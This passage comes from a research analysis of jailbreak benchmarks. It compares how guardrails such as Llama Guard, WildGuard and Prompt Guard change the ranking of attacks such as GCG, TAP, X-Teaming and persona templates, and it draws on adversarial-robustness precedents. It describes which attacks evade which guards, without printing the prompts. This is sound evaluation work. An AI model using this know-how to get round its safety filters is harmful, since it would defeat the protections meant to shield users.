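| TAP | 53 | 63 | 60 | 4 | 10 | 57 | 5 | 6 |
| Public prompts | 47 | 19 | 25 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| MultiJail | 25 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 19 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| ActorAttack | 24 | 22 | 23 | 15 | 17 | 24 | 14 | 10 |
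| Tau-b | | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Llama Guard preserves much of the undefended ranking, partly because it has so little effect. WildGuard and GuardReasoner are far more effective, and under them the undefended ranking is almost useless for predicting which of two attacks will do better. ActorAttack, which ranks last of nine without a guard, ranks third under both versions of GuardReasoner and fourth under both versions of WildGuard.

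First place is nevertheless very stable. On Vicuna, X-Teaming leads without a guard and with all 13 set-ups, never scoring below 90%. On Llama-3 it also leads in every case except SmoothLLM, where ActorAttack is ahead by 89% to 85%. That exception looks doubtful, because ActorAttack scored 23% on undefended Llama-3 and there is no obvious reason why SmoothLLM's random typing errors would quadruple the success of a fixed set of prompts. The 89% figure also explains why SmoothLLM has the worst average of all the guardrails on Llama-3. Without ActorAttack, its average is 23.0%, compared with 23.8% for no defence.

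The test design partly explains X-Teaming's lead, because X-Teaming could adjust to each guard and most of its rivals could not. But TAP and LLM-Fuzzer could also adjust, and both still fell to 5% or less when WildGuard or GuardReasoner screened the input on Vicuna. X-Teaming seems to do better because it spreads the request over several turns.

No guardrail is strong against every type of attack. GuardReasoner has the lowest average attack success rate when it screens inputs, at 13.5% on Llama-3 and 15.6% on Vicuna, but X-Teaming still succeeds on more than 90% of requests with either model. X-Teaming's lowest success rate in the study is 64%, against GradientCuff on Llama-3, but it succeeds 93% of the time against the same guard on Vicuna.

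Prompt Guard is the most selective. On Vicuna it let through no more than 3% of the GCG, LLM-Fuzzer and public prompts, but at least 96% of the prompts from TAP, DrAttack, MultiJail and the two multi-turn attacks. Only AutoDAN, at 37%, was in between. This fits Prompt Guard's training on recognisable jailbreaks. DrAttack rose from fourth place to second only because the guard blocked two attacks that had ranked above it.

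The study also reports a pass rate, which for input guards is the same measure as Chu and colleagues' bypass rate and so includes prompts that would not have worked anyway. Llama Guard passed 56% of the public prompts but only 41% of the successful ones. For output guards, the pass rate always equals the attack success rate, apparently because it counts only the harmful answers that get through. GuardReasoner's output version has the best pass rate in the study, but that rate is not directly comparable with those of input guards.

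### Whether output guards disturb the order less

Output guards should arguably preserve rankings better. Attacks disguise requests in different ways, but they all aim for the same kind of answer. If a harmful answer looks much the same whatever prompt produced it, an output guard should remove about the same share of every attack's successes, and removing equal shares doesn't change the ranking.

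The tau-b values in the table don't support this. The output version's value is slightly higher than the input version's for Llama Guard, slightly lower for WildGuard and the same for GuardReasoner. For the six attacks that share their requests, the output versions look better only if we include LLM-Fuzzer. With it, tau-b is 0.33 for all three output versions, against 0.33, 0.15 and 0.07 for the input versions.

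The ranking of LLM-Fuzzer and DrAttack depends on whether the guard checks inputs or outputs. When WildGuard checks inputs, DrAttack succeeds 33% of the time and LLM-Fuzzer 1%. When it checks outputs, LLM-Fuzzer succeeds 41% of the time and DrAttack 9%. The ranking reverses in the same way with GuardReasoner. LLM-Fuzzer's templates are easy to recognise in a prompt, whereas DrAttack hides the harmful request in the prompt but produces answers that are recognisably harmful. LLM-Fuzzer's search also ran with the guard in place, so it may have found templates that produce answers the guard accepts.

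The survival shares are a more direct test, at least for attacks with fixed prompts. Among GCG, DrAttack and AutoDAN, which used the same requests, the share of each attack's successes that survive WildGuard ranges from 1% to 42% when it is an input guard, but only from 4% to 12% when it is an output guard. GuardReasoner's shares also become more equal, and both results are as expected if the argument is right. Llama Guard's shares do not become more equal. As an output guard, it leaves GCG with 45% of its successes, DrAttack with 50% and AutoDAN with 92%.

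The pattern is worse for the other attacks. When WildGuard filters outputs, ActorAttack keeps 69% of its successes and MultiJail keeps 76%. Models often answer in the language of the question, so many of the MultiJail answers were probably in Bengali, which a guard trained mostly on English might handle badly. But both attacks used different requests from the rest, which may explain some of the difference.

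These output guards received the prompt together with the answer, which makes them an imperfect test of whether the answers look alike. Xin and colleagues applied filters to the answers alone. They used 417 harmful requests, ten attacks, six filters and seven models. Their output detection rates cover all answers, including refusals, so the cleanest comparison is between attacks that nearly always succeed. On Mistral-7B, three attacks had success rates of 98% or 99%, and the filters flagged these percentages of their prompts and answers:

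| Attack | OpenAI moderation, prompts | OpenAI moderation, answers | Llama Guard, prompts | Llama Guard, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 71 | 34 | 87 | 69 |
| AutoDAN | 49 | 47 | 67 | 81 |
| Random search | 100 | 94 | 100 | 99 |

The rates in the answer columns vary by 60 points for OpenAI's filter and 30 for Llama Guard, about as much as the rates for prompts, so harmful answers do not all look alike. Both filters catch more of TAP's prompts than AutoDAN's but fewer of its answers, so TAP would rank below AutoDAN behind an input filter and above it behind an output filter. With 417 requests, these differences are too large to be sampling error. The filters may catch fewer of TAP's answers because its scenarios lead to milder or less direct ones, which the judge still labels harmful.

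The effect of encoding depends on whether the answer is encoded too. CodeChameleon turns the request into a programming task and encrypts the harmful part. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 71% of requests. OpenAI's filter flagged 10% of the prompts and 59% of the answers, while Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the answers. The answers were evidently readable enough for the filters to recognise them. An output guard should be much less effective against an attack that also has the model encrypt its answer, but neither study includes such an attack.

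DeepInception, which asks for the harmful content inside nested layers of a story, shows the opposite pattern. It succeeded on 62% of requests with Vicuna, where OpenAI's filter flagged 73% of the prompts but only 19% of the answers. Even if every flagged answer was harmful, the filter missed more than two thirds of the harmful ones. Llama Guard did better, flagging 53% of the answers. Whether harmful answers look alike therefore depends on the guard as well as on the attack.

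### False alarms and the threshold

A guard can reduce every attack to zero by blocking everything, so its detection rates are hard to interpret without its false alarms. Xin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. They report these rates for plain requests, with no jailbreak:

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
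|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, used as a filter | 99% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |

InjecGuard is a classifier for injected instructions, and o3 is a general reasoning model from OpenAI.

Wang and colleagues measured false alarms on 805 ordinary instructions and on 1,000 OR-Bench questions that sound harmful but are not. The version of SelfDefend that looks for harmful passages had the highest false-alarm rate on OR-Bench, at 22.1%. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench questions as an input guard and less than 5% as an output guard. The input version stops more attacks on average, but it is also stricter, and some of the difference between the two rankings could come from strictness alone.

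Perplexity filters make different mistakes, because they react to unusual text rather than sensitive subjects. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that code, web addresses and mathematics all tend to have high perplexity. Jain and colleagues found that their filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed version about 9%. They considered this too many for a filter that discards prompts, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) sets its threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes, which makes the filter more usable but lets attackers use more unusual text.

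Changing a threshold can change the ranking of attacks as well as their success rates. In an invented example, attack $A$ succeeds 80 times out of 100 without a defence, and attack $B$ succeeds 60 times. A guard then scores each prompt from 0 to 1. Half of $A$'s successful prompts score 0.95 and half score 0.2, while all of $B$'s score 0.6. If the guard blocks scores above 0.8, $A$ keeps 40 successes and $B$ keeps all 60, so $B$ now leads. If it blocks scores above 0.5, $A$ still keeps 40 but $B$ keeps none, so $A$ leads again, as it did without the guard.

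Both guard studies report each guard at a single setting, so they can't show how often this happens with real attacks. A fairer comparison would set every guard to the same false alarm rate, say 1% on the same harmless requests, before ranking the attacks. Repeating the ranking at 5% would show which attacks' ranks depend on the threshold.

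## Reused prompts and attacks adapted to the defence

Even if every guard were set to the same false-alarm rate, the ranking would still depend on how the tester obtained the attack prompts. Each column of Wang and colleagues' results, for example, mixes fixed prompts with attacks that ran a new search.

### Three ways to test an attack against a defence

Reusing prompts takes the least work. The tester runs each attack once, on the undefended model, then sends the saved prompts to the defended system and ranks the attacks by how many of their prompts still work. An attack may rank high because it is hard to block, or only because its prompts happen to lack the feature that this defence reacts to.

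A tester can instead rerun the attack with the same settings while the defence is in place. The search then gets its feedback from the defended system, so an attack that used strange-looking text because nothing penalised it may find a different kind of prompt. This ranks search procedures at a given budget. A fixed template such as AIM has no search, so rerunning it sends the same prompts.

The most demanding procedure is to study the defence, work out why the attack fails and redesign the attack. The ranking then reflects the skill and time that people put into adapting the attacks as well as the attacks themselves. Two attacks that are changed heavily enough may end up nearly the same, and it is then unclear what their places in the ranking refer to.

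Adaptive evaluation includes rerunning attacks as well as redesigning them, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) use "adaptive" only for attacks designed for the specific defence being tested.

### Why reused prompts give a lower bound

Chao and colleagues point out that prompts found on an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. When a saved prompt fails, a different one might still succeed.

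Let $\mathcal{P}_{A,i}$ be all the prompts that attack $A$ could produce for request $i$, and let $z_i(P)$ be 1 if prompt $P$ succeeds against the defended system and 0 if not. The best that $A$ could do is

$$s_A^{*}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{A,i}} z_i(P)$$

The saved prompt is one member of $\mathcal{P}_{A,i}$, so the rate with reused prompts, $s_A^{\text{reuse}}$, can't exceed $s_A^{*}$ (apart from judge errors). Call the difference between them $g_A$. At their best, $A$ is ahead of $B$ exactly when

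$$s_A^{\text{reuse}}-s_B^{\text{reuse}}>g_B-g_A$$

The order with reused prompts is therefore reliable if the two gaps are about equal. But a test with reused prompts doesn't measure the gaps, and they could easily be very different. Here is an invented example with 100 requests, in which the defence is a filter that blocks unusual text:

| Test | Successes for $A$ | Successes for $B$ |
|---|---|---|
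| No defence | 80 | 60 |
| Filter, reused prompts | 10 | 40 |
| Filter, both attacks run again | 55 | 45 |

Most of $A$'s saved prompts contain unusual text, and most of $B$'s are ordinary prose. With reused prompts, $B$ leads by 30 requests. When both attacks are run again, $A$ finds prompts that pass the filter and leads by 10. The filter therefore appears to reverse the undefended order if prompts are reused, but not if both attacks are rerun. The error can also favour $A$, if many of its saved prompts pass the filter and $B$ gains more from a new search.

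The figures of 55 and 45 are also lower bounds. If someone redesigned $B$ for this filter and reached 70, $B$ would lead again, but nobody would have made the same effort to adapt $A$.

All the reversals in the JailbreakBench data come from reused prompts. GCG's collapse on Vicuna with SmoothLLM is good evidence that its saved suffixes stop working, but much weaker evidence about how GCG would rank if it were run against SmoothLLM directly.

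Rerunning an attack against the defended system doesn't always give a higher success rate than reusing saved prompts, because the search for new prompts can get stuck. A careful tester would try both the saved and new prompts on each request and count the attack as successful if either works.

A lower bound on one attack's success rate can establish that it ranks above another attack if the other's success rate has a smaller upper bound. With Llama 2 as the screening model, Erase-and-Check guarantees that the suffix attacks it covers succeed on at most 8% of AdvBench requests. If a role-play template succeeded on 30% of the same requests, it would rank above all of those suffix attacks, however well anyone adapted them. Few commonly used defences have such guarantees.

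### JailbreakBench's choice and the case for fixed prompts

Chao and colleagues standardised how JailbreakBench evaluates defences but did not standardise the attacks, because they expected attacks to differ across defences. People who submit attacks can choose any settings, use suffixes of any length and work with or without access to the model's weights. They may not use the benchmark's judge, since an attack could then overfit to it.

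The benchmark's own defence results nevertheless come from reusing saved prompts. Chao and colleagues call this possibly the simplest type of evaluation and note that more sophisticated attacks might score higher.

Letting attackers choose their methods also makes attacks harder to compare. Even in tests without a defence, random search had a hand-tuned template and a precomputed starting suffix, while GCG and PAIR ran with default settings. Some of random search's lead may come from that extra preparation. A leaderboard of adapted attacks would have the same problem on a larger scale.

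Fixed prompts also need far fewer queries. GCG uses about 256,000 queries per request, so rerunning it on 100 requests against each of five defences would take about 128 million queries for one target model. Reusing its prompts takes 500, not counting the extra copies that SmoothLLM makes.

Fixed prompts are also easier to reproduce, because another group can send the same text. They isolate the effect of the defence, since nothing else changes between the two tests. A new search for prompts adds random variation, which may explain TAP's unexpected rise behind the perplexity filter in Wang and colleagues' tests.

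Another argument for fixed prompts is that many people who try to jailbreak a model probably copy a prompt they have found. The success rate of saved prompts directly measures the risk from these users, even though it is only a lower bound for attacks adapted to the defence. The argument is strongest for popular templates like AIM, where running the attack again means reusing the same prompt. It is weak for a suffix that GCG optimised for one test request on one model, because hardly anyone would have a reason to copy it.

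A company can reuse prompts to check whether last year's public jailbreaks still work. To learn which attack a determined opponent is most likely to succeed with, it needs to run the attacks themselves against the defended system, and preferably have someone adapt them to the defence.

### The precedent from image classification

Researchers studying image classifiers met this problem several years earlier. Their attacks make small changes to an image to make the classifier mislabel it. A common rule allows each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

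Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them disrupted the gradients that the usual attacks follow, which made those attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Using attacks adapted to this, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

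They also used the order of attacks as a warning sign. An attacker with full access to a model can do anything that an attacker without access can do, so the best attack with full access should be at least as strong. If an attack without access does better, the full-access attack has probably got stuck. Such a reversal is evidence of a bad test and only weak evidence of which attack is better.

The closest parallel to reusing jailbreak prompts comes from DeepSec, a platform that tested 16 attacks on 13 defended models. DeepSec created the altered images on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis*, objected that this undermined the purpose of the evaluation, and compared it to testing one cipher with an attack built to break another. He also objected to DeepSec averaging results over attacks, because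 security depends on the worst case.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some form of adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they studied, although almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks in their original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without changing it for the new one. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were generally simpler than those in the original papers. No single strategy worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adapting attacks to defences cannot be fully automated.

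### Scoring by the worst case

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took a more practical approach. They combined four attacks with fixed settings into a test called AutoAttack, and ran all four against each defended model. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The equivalent score for jailbreaks, over a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, is

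$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} z_{ia}$$

where $z_{ia}$ is 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 if not.

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Its components are two versions of a gradient attack (APGD-CE and APGD-DLR), FAB, which looks for the smallest change that works, and Square Attack, which uses random search without gradients. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent, for models by Madry, Xiao and Pang and their respective colleagues:

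| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Xiao | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks on Madry's model and the strongest on Xiao's. FAB broke every image on Pang's model and none of the correctly classified images on Xiao's. All four attacks ran directly against each defended model, so reused examples can't explain these changes in ranking. Rerunning jailbreak attacks against each defence might remove some reversals, but there is no reason to expect it to make the ranking stable.

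A worst-case score doesn't require knowing the ranking in advance, because the tester runs every attack. Adding a weak attack can't lower this score, though it can lower an average. However, the attacks' individual success rates don't determine the score, because it also depends on how much their successes overlap. On Vicuna with synonym substitution, the four JailbreakBench rates add up to 52% and the highest is 22%, so the worst-case score for the saved prompts could be anywhere from 22% to 52%. An attack with a low success rate may still be worth including if it works on requests where the others fail.

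In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. JailbreakBench later reused the leaderboard's code but took the opposite approach to RobustBench, which fixes the standard attacks and excludes defences they can't test reliably, such as randomised classifiers. RobustBench also accepts adaptive evaluations from other researchers, because even a good fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses. On Xiao's model, running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one cut robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns users when Square Attack substantially improves on the gradient attacks, the sign that Athalye and colleagues described.

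These benchmarks mainly rank defences. *AttackBench* (2024), which evaluates gradient attacks on image classifiers, notes that earlier benchmarks had no measure that combined an attack's results across models. Attacks' scores on a single model can also be very close. Croce and colleagues found that the best and second-best attacks on Madry's model differed by only 0.03 percentage points. They recommended comparing attacks on many models to avoid overfitting to one or two familiar defences.

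### What carries over to language models

Language-model defences also need to be tested against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the language-model defences they examined failed under adaptive evaluation, though many had looked strong in their original tests. Worst-case scoring also makes sense for language models, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

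A fixed set of attacks is harder to justify. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on language models lack the clear limits that made image attacks comparable. With a limit on pixel changes, every attack searches the same set of images and has the same best possible score, so a ranking measures only how well each one searches. Jailbreak attacks search different sets of prompts, so a ranking of them also depends on which prompts each attack is allowed to use.

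Automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people and reliably found the worst cases. Rando and colleagues point out that human experts often still find the strongest attacks on language models, because text is hard to optimise and success is hard to define. An automated set of jailbreaks therefore probably gives a looser lower bound on worst-case attack success than AutoAttack does for image classifiers, and how loose it is may vary a great deal between defences.

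Applied to language models, RobustBench's restrictions would exclude SmoothLLM because it is random, and probably most filters, because a yes-or-no decision provides no useful gradient. Few of the defences that developers add to language models would remain.

A worst-case score also accumulates the jailbreak judge's mistakes, a problem that doesn't arise with image classifiers, whose labels are either right or wrong. If ten attacks all fail and the judge wrongly counts 5% of the responses as successes, the worst-case score will be about 40%, assuming independent errors.

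Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific progress work on narrower, well-defined problems. One possible example is a jailbreak limited to a prefix of fixed length. All attacks would then have the same best possible score, which would make their ranking much easier to interpret. But the limit would exclude long role-play templates and translated requests, so it couldn't show how a defence changes the ranking of suffix attacks relative to role-play scenarios.

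## Results from benchmarks that cross many attacks with many defences

To compare suffixes with role-play templates and translated requests, a benchmark has to run them all against the same defences, and few do. *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists four other frameworks for testing jailbreaks. Of these, HarmBench has 18 attacks and EasyJailbreak has 12, but neither has any defences. According to Luo and Han, an early grid by Xu and colleagues (2024) crossed 9 attacks with 7 defences, and later projects, including TeleAI-Safety (2025), have widened the coverage.

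JailbreakRadar and PandaGuard both publish a success rate for every attack under every defence. Neither paper's main text gives a rank correlation, but a reader can compute one from the tables.

### Sixteen attacks and eight defences

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models, including Llama-3.1, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The paper is the published version of the 2024 study that tested Zulu prompts, and it uses the same 160 questions and one more model. GPT-4-Turbo judged the responses. Attacks that rewrite their prompts could make up to 50 changes per question, and GCG and a similar attack, COLD, had 500 optimisation steps.

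The researchers then added eight defences, one at a time and all together. Their table leaves out the 17th attack, which changes the model's sampling settings instead of the prompt. The results are almost certainly for prompts reused from the undefended tests, because none of the 144 success rates with defences is higher than the same attack's rate without them. That would be very unlikely if the attacks had searched for new prompts against each defence.

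The rates below are averages over models, in per cent. "LG" stands for Llama Guard, in three versions that all screen the prompt.

| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | Moderation | Perplexity | LG 1 | LG 2 | LG 3 | Erase-and-Check | Prompt Guard | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 87 | 79 | 87 | 87 | 50 | 51 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 70 | 61 | 69 | 70 | 36 | 38 | 36 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
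| TAP | 65 | 59 | 65 | 65 | 50 | 43 | 38 | 35 | 59 | 19 |
| PAIR | 64 | 57 | 63 | 64 | 46 | 37 | 33 | 33 | 56 | 16 |
| DrAttack | 63 | 55 | 63 | 63 | 59 | 59 | 41 | 58 | 57 | 36 |
| AIM | 62 | 54 | 61 | 62 | 32 | 36 | 33 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz | 58 | 50 | 50 | 58 | 40 | 30 | 18 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG | 57 | 51 | 57 | 9 | 38 | 28 | 17 | 46 | 12 | 2 |
| MasterKey | 56 | 50 | 56 | 56 | 27 | 29 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
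| COLD | 45 | 38 | 44 | 45 | 29 | 29 | 25 | 34 | 39 | 17 |
| Developer Mode (Ranti) | 43 | 38 | 42 | 43 | 13 | 21 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer Mode v2 | 43 | 39 | 42 | 43 | 29 | 28 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvPrompter | 34 | 26 | 34 | 34 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 24 | 29 | 4 |
| Zulu | 30 | 25 | 30 | 4 | 30 | 29 | 24 | 30 | 29 | 4 |
| Base64, combined | 28 | 24 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 28 | 6 |
| Base64 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 3 | 15 | 16 | 2 |

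GPTFuzz is the attack that Wang and colleagues call LLM-Fuzzer. MasterKey rewrites a persona template, and AdvPrompter uses a trained model to write suffixes. The combined version of Base64 adds instructions about the form of the answer.

Sixteen attacks make 120 pairs. Without a defence, one pair ties, the two Developer Mode templates. With Llama Guard 3, 88 pairs keep their order, 29 reverse and two tie, so

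$$\tau_b=\frac{88-29}{\sqrt{119\times118}}=0.50$$

The next table gives the same calculation for each defence. Many reversals involve attacks that were nearly level before or after the defence, so the table also counts large reversals, in which one attack led by at least 10 points before the defence and trailed by at least 10 points after it.

| Defence | Average rate | Pairs that keep their order | Reversed pairs | Large reversals | Tau-b | Leading attack |
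|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | 50 | 116 | 2 | 0 | 0.96 | Random search |
| Self-reminder | 45 | 115 | 2 | 0 | 0.95 | Random search |
| Perplexity filter | 47 | 110 | 9 | 6 | 0.85 | Random search |
| Llama Guard 2 | 32 | 100 | 13 | 0 | 0.75 | DrAttack |
| Llama Guard 1 | 34 | 95 | 22 | 2 | 0.62 | DrAttack |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22 | 88 | 29 | 9 | 0.50 | DrAttack |
| Erase-and-Check | 21 | 64 | 53 | 28 | 0.09 | DrAttack |
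| Prompt Guard | 20 | 52 | 52 | 40 | 0.00 | TAP |
| All eight | 7 | 45 | 52 | 9 | −0.07 | DrAttack |

The average success rate with no defence is 51%, so the defences that preserve the ranking are mostly those that lower the rate only slightly. OpenAI's moderation filter blocks about one in fifty of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. But the strength of a defence doesn't determine how much it reorders the attacks. Llama Guard 3, Erase-and-Check and Prompt Guard all reduce the average to between 20% and 22%, with tau values of 0.50, 0.09 and 0.00 respectively.

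Prompt Guard causes real reversals in the ranking of attacks. For example, random search leads TAP by 22 points without a defence but trails it by 59 points with Prompt Guard. The rank correlation (tau) is about as low when all eight defences are used together, but only 9 of the 52 reversals are large. Much of this reordering is a floor effect, because seven attacks score exactly 0% and five more score 6% or less.

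### Attacks that start from a template

Chu and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether an attack starts from a human-written template, which they call a seed. Seven of the 16 attacks do: the three persona templates, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz, random search and MasterKey. These attacks produce prompts that resemble one another and differ from ordinary requests, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. The researchers conclude that such attacks have high success rates but little practical value, and suggest giving them lower priority in future work.

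The explanation fits the Prompt Guard results well. Every seed-based attack falls to 1% or less, while every other attack stays at 12% or more. Of the 52 reversed pairs, 43 consist of a seed-based attack and one without a seed.

Whether an attack is seed-based explains less about the results under the other defences. Random search keeps first place under the self-reminder, the moderation filter and the perplexity filter. Under Llama Guard 3 it keeps only 11% of its successes, while AIM and AutoDAN, which are also seed-based, keep about half of theirs, so Llama Guard 3 must react to something other than the seed. Under Erase-and-Check, GPTFuzz keeps half its successes and the other six attacks keep less than a tenth. A developer who runs a classifier like Prompt Guard can reasonably worry less about seed-based attacks, but these results don't support the same advice for systems without one.

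The Erase-and-Check results also conflict with JailbreakBench, where random search ranked first on all four models under the same defence. In this test, random search's success rate drops to 6%, far behind GCG's 46%. GCG kept 81% of its successes here, compared with 21% on Vicuna in JailbreakBench.

The questions probably explain much of this. In six of JailbreakRadar's 16 categories, the plain questions succeed at least 78% of the time. GCG leaves the question readable, so once Erase-and-Check has deleted the suffix, the screening model checks a question that may be fairly harmless and lets it through. Random search puts the same question inside a long template that looks suspicious whatever the question is. GCG's 46% is close to the 42% that plain questions score with no defence, which suggests that many of its surviving successes are answers to questions that hardly needed a jailbreak.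 Such successes are much less likely with JailbreakBench's requests.

Four attacks do worse on average than the plain questions, so the ranking without defences partly measures how much an attack worsens results.

The averages are also flawed because they don't all cover the same models. GCG, COLD, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter need access to a model's weights, so their rates cover only the five open models on which the researchers could run them, while the rates for the other 12 attacks cover all nine models. GCG is eighth in the table, but on those five models its 57% ties it with TAP for third. When only the other 12 attacks are ranked, the tau values are similar to those for the full set, at 0.98 for the self-reminder, 0.48 for Llama Guard 3, 0.20 for Erase-and-Check and 0.13 for Prompt Guard, so the difference in models doesn't explain the reordering.

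The last column of the defence table also shows how much the defences overlap. If they acted independently, TAP's survival share under all eight together would be the product of its shares under each, or 0.13, and its success rate would be 9%. Its actual rate was 19%. For DrAttack, the predicted rate is 26% and the actual rate was 36%. Prompts that get past one defence are therefore more likely than average to get past the next.

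### Twenty attacks on 49 models

Shen and colleagues tested far more models in PandaGuard: 49, from small open ones to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They used JailbreakBench's 100 requests and counted a response as a success only if a language-model judge gave it the top score of 10. Their software includes 12 defences, but the published grid covers nine.

Llama-3.1-8B helped write the prompts for every attack that needs a helper model, and did the paraphrasing and checking for the defences. Using a single model keeps differences between helpers out of the comparison, but puts attacks that tailor their prompts to a target at a disadvantage. GCG, for example, succeeded on only 4% of requests, compared with 3% for plain requests. This is unsurprising, because Chu and colleagues found in the 2024 version of their study that GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna did worse on other models than the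 plain questions.

The paper's text refers to 19 attacks, but the grid shows 20. Six of the 20, including GCG and COLD, do not score above 5% in any column. The table gives the scores of the other 14 as percentages, averaged over the models.

| Attack | No defence | Smooth-LLM | RPO | Perplexity | Refusal examples | Self-reminder | Self-check | Goal priority | Semantic smoothing | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
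| Random search | 35 | 25 | 38 | 35 | 30 | 26 | 15 | 28 | 5 | 5 |
| AIM | 23 | 19 | 23 | 22 | 19 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Past tense | 20 | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 16 | 15 |
| GPTFuzz | 18 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| AutoDAN | 17 | 15 | 16 | 19 | 16 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| ReNeLLM | 17 | 13 | 14 | 19 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Future tense | 15 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 11 |
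| Developer Mode (Ranti) | 15 | 11 | 12 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 4 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Better DAN | 15 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 19 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-GPT v2 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 12 | 4 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Developer Mode v2 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| TAP | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| PAIR | 8 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepInception | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
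| Tau-b, all 20 attacks | | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Tau-b, these 14 | | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The two tense attacks rewrite the request as a question about the past or the future. Better DAN and Anti-GPT are persona templates. The self-check has a language model assess whether it is being tricked.

The two bottom rows differ considerably because the six weak attacks sit at or near the bottom in every column. Nearly all of the 84 pairs they form with the other 14 attacks therefore keep their order, which raises tau. Without the weak attacks, the undefended ranking does not predict the order under paraphrasing or semantic smoothing. Adding attacks that don't work could raise the rank correlation of any benchmark in the same way.

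The 14 attacks make 91 pairs, eight of which tie without a defence. Under paraphrasing, 40 of the other 83 pairs keep their order, 38 reverse and five tie. Those five are the only ties under paraphrasing, so the denominator of tau-b is $\sqrt{83\times86}$, or about 84.5, and tau-b is $(40-38)/84.5$, or 0.02.

Random search leads without a defence and under seven of the nine defences, but the past-tense attack leads under paraphrasing and semantic smoothing. This reversal is large enough to trust, since random search falls from 35% to 5% while the past-tense attack falls only from 20% to 15%. Each rate is an average over 49 models and 100 requests, so even 5% represents more than 200 successes. The past-tense attack depends only on the tense of the question, which a sensible paraphrase need not change.

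Shen and colleagues call paraphrasing and semantic smoothing exceptionally robust, which is true on average. These two and the self-check have the lowest mean attack success rates of the nine defences, at 4% to 5%, compared with 12% for no defence. But the measured protection depends on the attack used. Paraphrasing stops 86% of the random-search attacks that succeed without a defence, compared with 25% for the past-tense attack.

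In the paper's own ranking of attacks, random search comes first at 24%, followed by AIM at 15% and past tense at 13%. These averages seem to combine the undefended tests with all nine defences, since the ten figures for random search in the grid average 24%. This ranking favours attacks that do well against the defences the benchmark happens to include. If it included more rewriting defences, the past-tense attack would overtake AIM.

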